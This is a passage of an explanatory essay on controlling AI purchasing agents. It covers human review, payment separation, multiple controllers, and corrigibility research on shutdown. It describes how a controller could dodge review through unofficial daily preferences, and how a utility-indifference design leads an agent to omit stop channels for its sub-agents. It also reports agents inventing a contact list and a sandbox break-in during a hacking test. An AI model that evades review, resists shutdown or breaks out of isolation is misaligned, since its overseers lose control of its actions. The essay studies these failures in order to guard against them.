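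Reid and colleagues recommend human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. Every purchase order is external, so the wholesaler would have to interpret that list narrowly. They also recommend limiting reviewers' workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. Reserving decisions for human review causes delays, for example when the wholesaler urgently needs a new supplier on a Saturday. The controller could also avoid review by telling its agents every morning to prefer fast suppliers, without calling this a rule.

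Separating planning from payment protects against a different kind of loss. Companies have long kept the employee who chooses a supplier from also paying the bill. Similarly, the controller could choose suppliers while a separate program made the payments, and only when the order, the warehouse's delivery record and the invoice matched. The payment program must check these records itself. This would stop the controller from paying for paper that never arrived, but it wouldn't prevent the $255 loss, because the expensive paper does arrive and the invoice is correct. If 2 per cent of 1,000 weekly invoices failed to match for innocent reasons and each took ten minutes to sort out, the extra work would take three hours and 20 minutes a week.

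A mistake matters less if someone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email or executing a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email. A purchase becomes hard to reverse once the supplier accepts it, because the wholesaler then depends on the supplier's cooperation, the contract or a court. The wholesaler could pay for a right to cancel. At 1 per cent of the price, this would cost $40 on the $4,000 paper order. If cancelling a bad order avoids a $255 loss, the manager would have to catch and cancel one more than about 16 per cent of the time for the right to save money. It is therefore not worth buying for routine paper, but may be for a large order from an unfamiliar supplier.

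Time limits on a controller's authority can shorten a bad arrangement. A controller that loses $25,500 a week costs $331,500 over a 13-week quarter. If its authority expired every four weeks and the manager caught the problem in the first review before renewal, the loss would stop at $102,000. But the time limit saves nothing if the manager renews without checking, and an expiry in the middle of a negotiation may lose a good deal.

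The wholesaler could also run more than one controller. In the simplest case, two controllers each propose a spending level and the manager always takes the lower one. If their biases are 0.2 and 0.4, she spends θ + 0.2, the level the less biased controller prefers. Neither can gain by changing its proposal, because the less biased one already has its preferred outcome and the other can't raise the lower figure. The manager has to pay for two systems, and she gains nothing if both have the same bias.

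Two controllers that are meant to check each other may make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Using models from different companies helps only partly. In AI Village, a public experiment that mixed models in this way, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The two controllers should therefore not share files either.

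### Stopping every agent

If these limits fail, the manager needs to be able to stop the whole system. Switching off the controller isn't enough, because its 20 local agents may keep placing orders and may have started helper agents of their own.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Their requirements for a safe shutdown are that the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, and that it neither prevents people from pressing the button nor causes it to be pressed. Any agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

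They tried to meet these requirements by making the agent indifferent to the button. The agent pursues its normal goal, U_N, until someone presses the button, and a shutdown goal, U_S, afterwards. If it is stopped, it also receives a compensation

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

The compensation makes being stopped worth as much to the agent, on average, as carrying on. This gives the agent no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent or cause a shutdown, but it also gives it no reason to keep shutdown working. Suppose a controller can start its local agents with or without a stop channel, and the channel slows the work slightly.

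| | U_N if not stopped | U_S if stopped | Compensation f | Total if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop channel | 99 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| Without a stop channel | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The controller leaves out the channel to gain a single point, because the compensation cancels the enormous penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain or how large the penalty. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

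Today's controllers don't calculate such compensations, but a similar problem can arise. For example, a controller scored only on punctuality gains nothing by making its helpers easy to stop.

Researchers have since proposed several ways to meet the requirement. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that, under certain conditions, would not build sub-agents that can't be shut down. It also argues that advanced agents would probably avoid building unstoppable sub-agents for subtasks even if they weren't designed to avoid it. At the wholesaler, however, this might only ensure that the controller can stop its local agents, but the manager needs to be able to stop them herself.

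*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The goals are weighted to prevent any gain on the task from outweighing a higher goal, so saving time would not justify leaving out a stop channel. Nayebi claims that the chance of a safety violation stays bounded even for agents that create other agents and have learned these goals imperfectly. But he proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, although such a check is feasible over a limited period.

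In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes rewarding an agent as if it had refused any correction, plus a small bonus for accepting it. To extend this to agents that create others, Hudson requires every new agent to meet the same standard, and assumes for now that the actions that would create a noncompliant agent can be listed. At the wholesaler, starting a new language-model agent clearly counts as creating an agent. A script that reorders paper every Monday may or may not count, but if a stop misses the script, the wholesaler will keep buying paper.

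The wholesaler can avoid part of this theoretical problem by not relying on the controller to pass on the stop command. Reid and colleagues describe "recursive shutdown", in which an orchestrator that is shutting down tells its sub-agents to do the same. If each of 20 agents independently receives the message 99 per cent of the time, all of them stop only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). A controller whose goals favour keeping its agents running could also fail to send the message. The software that runs the agents should therefore keep its own list of them and cancel all their credentials when the manager stops the system. It must also interrupt tasks already under way, since an agent that passed a permission check on Monday morning could otherwise keep buying all day.

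Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting every agent's lifespan and capping the number that can run at once. If credentials expire after an hour, a local agent that misses the stop command can place about one more order at its usual pace of 50 orders per 40-hour week. A cap of 25 agents would prevent the controller from starting hundreds of helpers. Both limits must come from outside the controller. Short-lived credentials can also interrupt legitimate work if the renewal service fails.

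Someone also has to decide what happens to unfinished work. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent on a building site should stop its machines immediately, which might endanger people nearby, or first take down what it has built, which might keep parts of the agent running for days. When the manager stops her purchasing system, suppliers will still deliver the orders they have accepted. Before an emergency, she should arrange to have a list of those orders and someone to receive the goods.

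Soares and colleagues' rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown may be too strict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it, because encouraging a shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. If the office-supplies agent receives an order for 200,000 cartons, it should likewise be free to ask the manager to stop the system.

### Whether ordinary management is enough

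These limits resemble the ones companies place on employees. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025) that they should work for AI agents too. People could give agents routine tasks and keep the larger decisions for themselves. He thinks AI safety researchers too readily assume that people will instead hand over more and more power and then have to hope the AI systems are benevolent.

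Lee points out that some controls work better on software than on people. An employee does many jobs and needs access to many things, but a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires. For important decisions, companies already ask for a written proposal and review it before carrying it out. An AI system might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months, so a month of review would add little to the total time. The reviewers may also have information the AI system lacks, such as a goal the chief executive forgot to mention. Lee also doesn't think scheming changes much, since organisations have always had to guard against managers who serve themselves.

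The delegation model supports part of this argument. A modest ceiling on the controller's authority does very little harm if the controller is loyal and prevents a lot of harm if it isn't. But narrow access suits the office-supplies agent better than the controller, whose job is to combine information from all 20 product groups.

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned in 2024 that organisations might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to competitors that did. Lee replies that many banks and hospitals could already work faster with less bureaucracy, but keep it because mistakes are so costly. The wholesaler's figures support him. At $40 an hour, 50 hours of checking costs $2,000 a week, which would pay for itself even if it prevented only a tenth of the $25,500 loss. However, the $2,000 appears in the accounts, while the loss is hidden in slightly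 higher prices. A competitor that skips the checks will look cheaper to run, so the wholesaler's owners may wrongly conclude that checking isn't worth the money.

Lee's factory is also a favourable example because nobody is in a hurry. In the Understanding AI comments, a reader asked whether anyone would want a bodyguard whose decisions had to wait for review. Lee agreed that combat is one of the harder cases. He expects armies to let machines make tactical decisions, with some bad consequences, while people continue to decide strategy. Purchasing falls in between. An order for paper due on Thursday can wait an hour for approval, but a discount that expires in ten minutes can't. For such offers, the manager has to set limits in advance and accept some mistakes within them.

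If 10,000 local agents placed 50 orders each, checking every order would take 25,000 hours a week, or 625 full-time reviewers. Each check would still be worth its cost, because losses would grow in proportion to the orders. But checks on single orders miss problems that the agents create together, so Reid and colleagues want companies to test and monitor the whole system. They add that overloaded reviewers can eventually lose the skills they need, often before anything visibly goes wrong.

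Reid and colleagues' analysis supports Lee in one respect. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can apply most of the recommended controls itself, many of which are ordinary management. But if a supplier also uses an AI agent, the wholesaler can't inspect that agent's instructions or switch it off, and must rely on contracts and shared technical rules. Reid and colleagues selected and organised existing evidence without running a new experiment, so they can't say how often these failures occur.

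Another reader objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving. Lee answered that they really disagreed about how much intelligence can achieve, and that he doesn't expect superintelligence. His case for sandboxes rested on the claim that coding agents in isolated virtual machines couldn't affect the outside world, and the Hugging Face break-in has since weakened that case. The break-in happened during a hacking test, so it is weak evidence about purchasing agents, but it shows that a company can't rely on isolation instead of checking what its agents do.

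Lee also expects organisations to learn from their mistakes. Some lawyers who filed AI-written briefs without checking them got into serious trouble, and the profession became more careful. But lawyers learned from those errors because they came out in court. No court will review the printer-paper order, and the wholesaler could lose $25,500 a week for years without anyone noticing a mistake.
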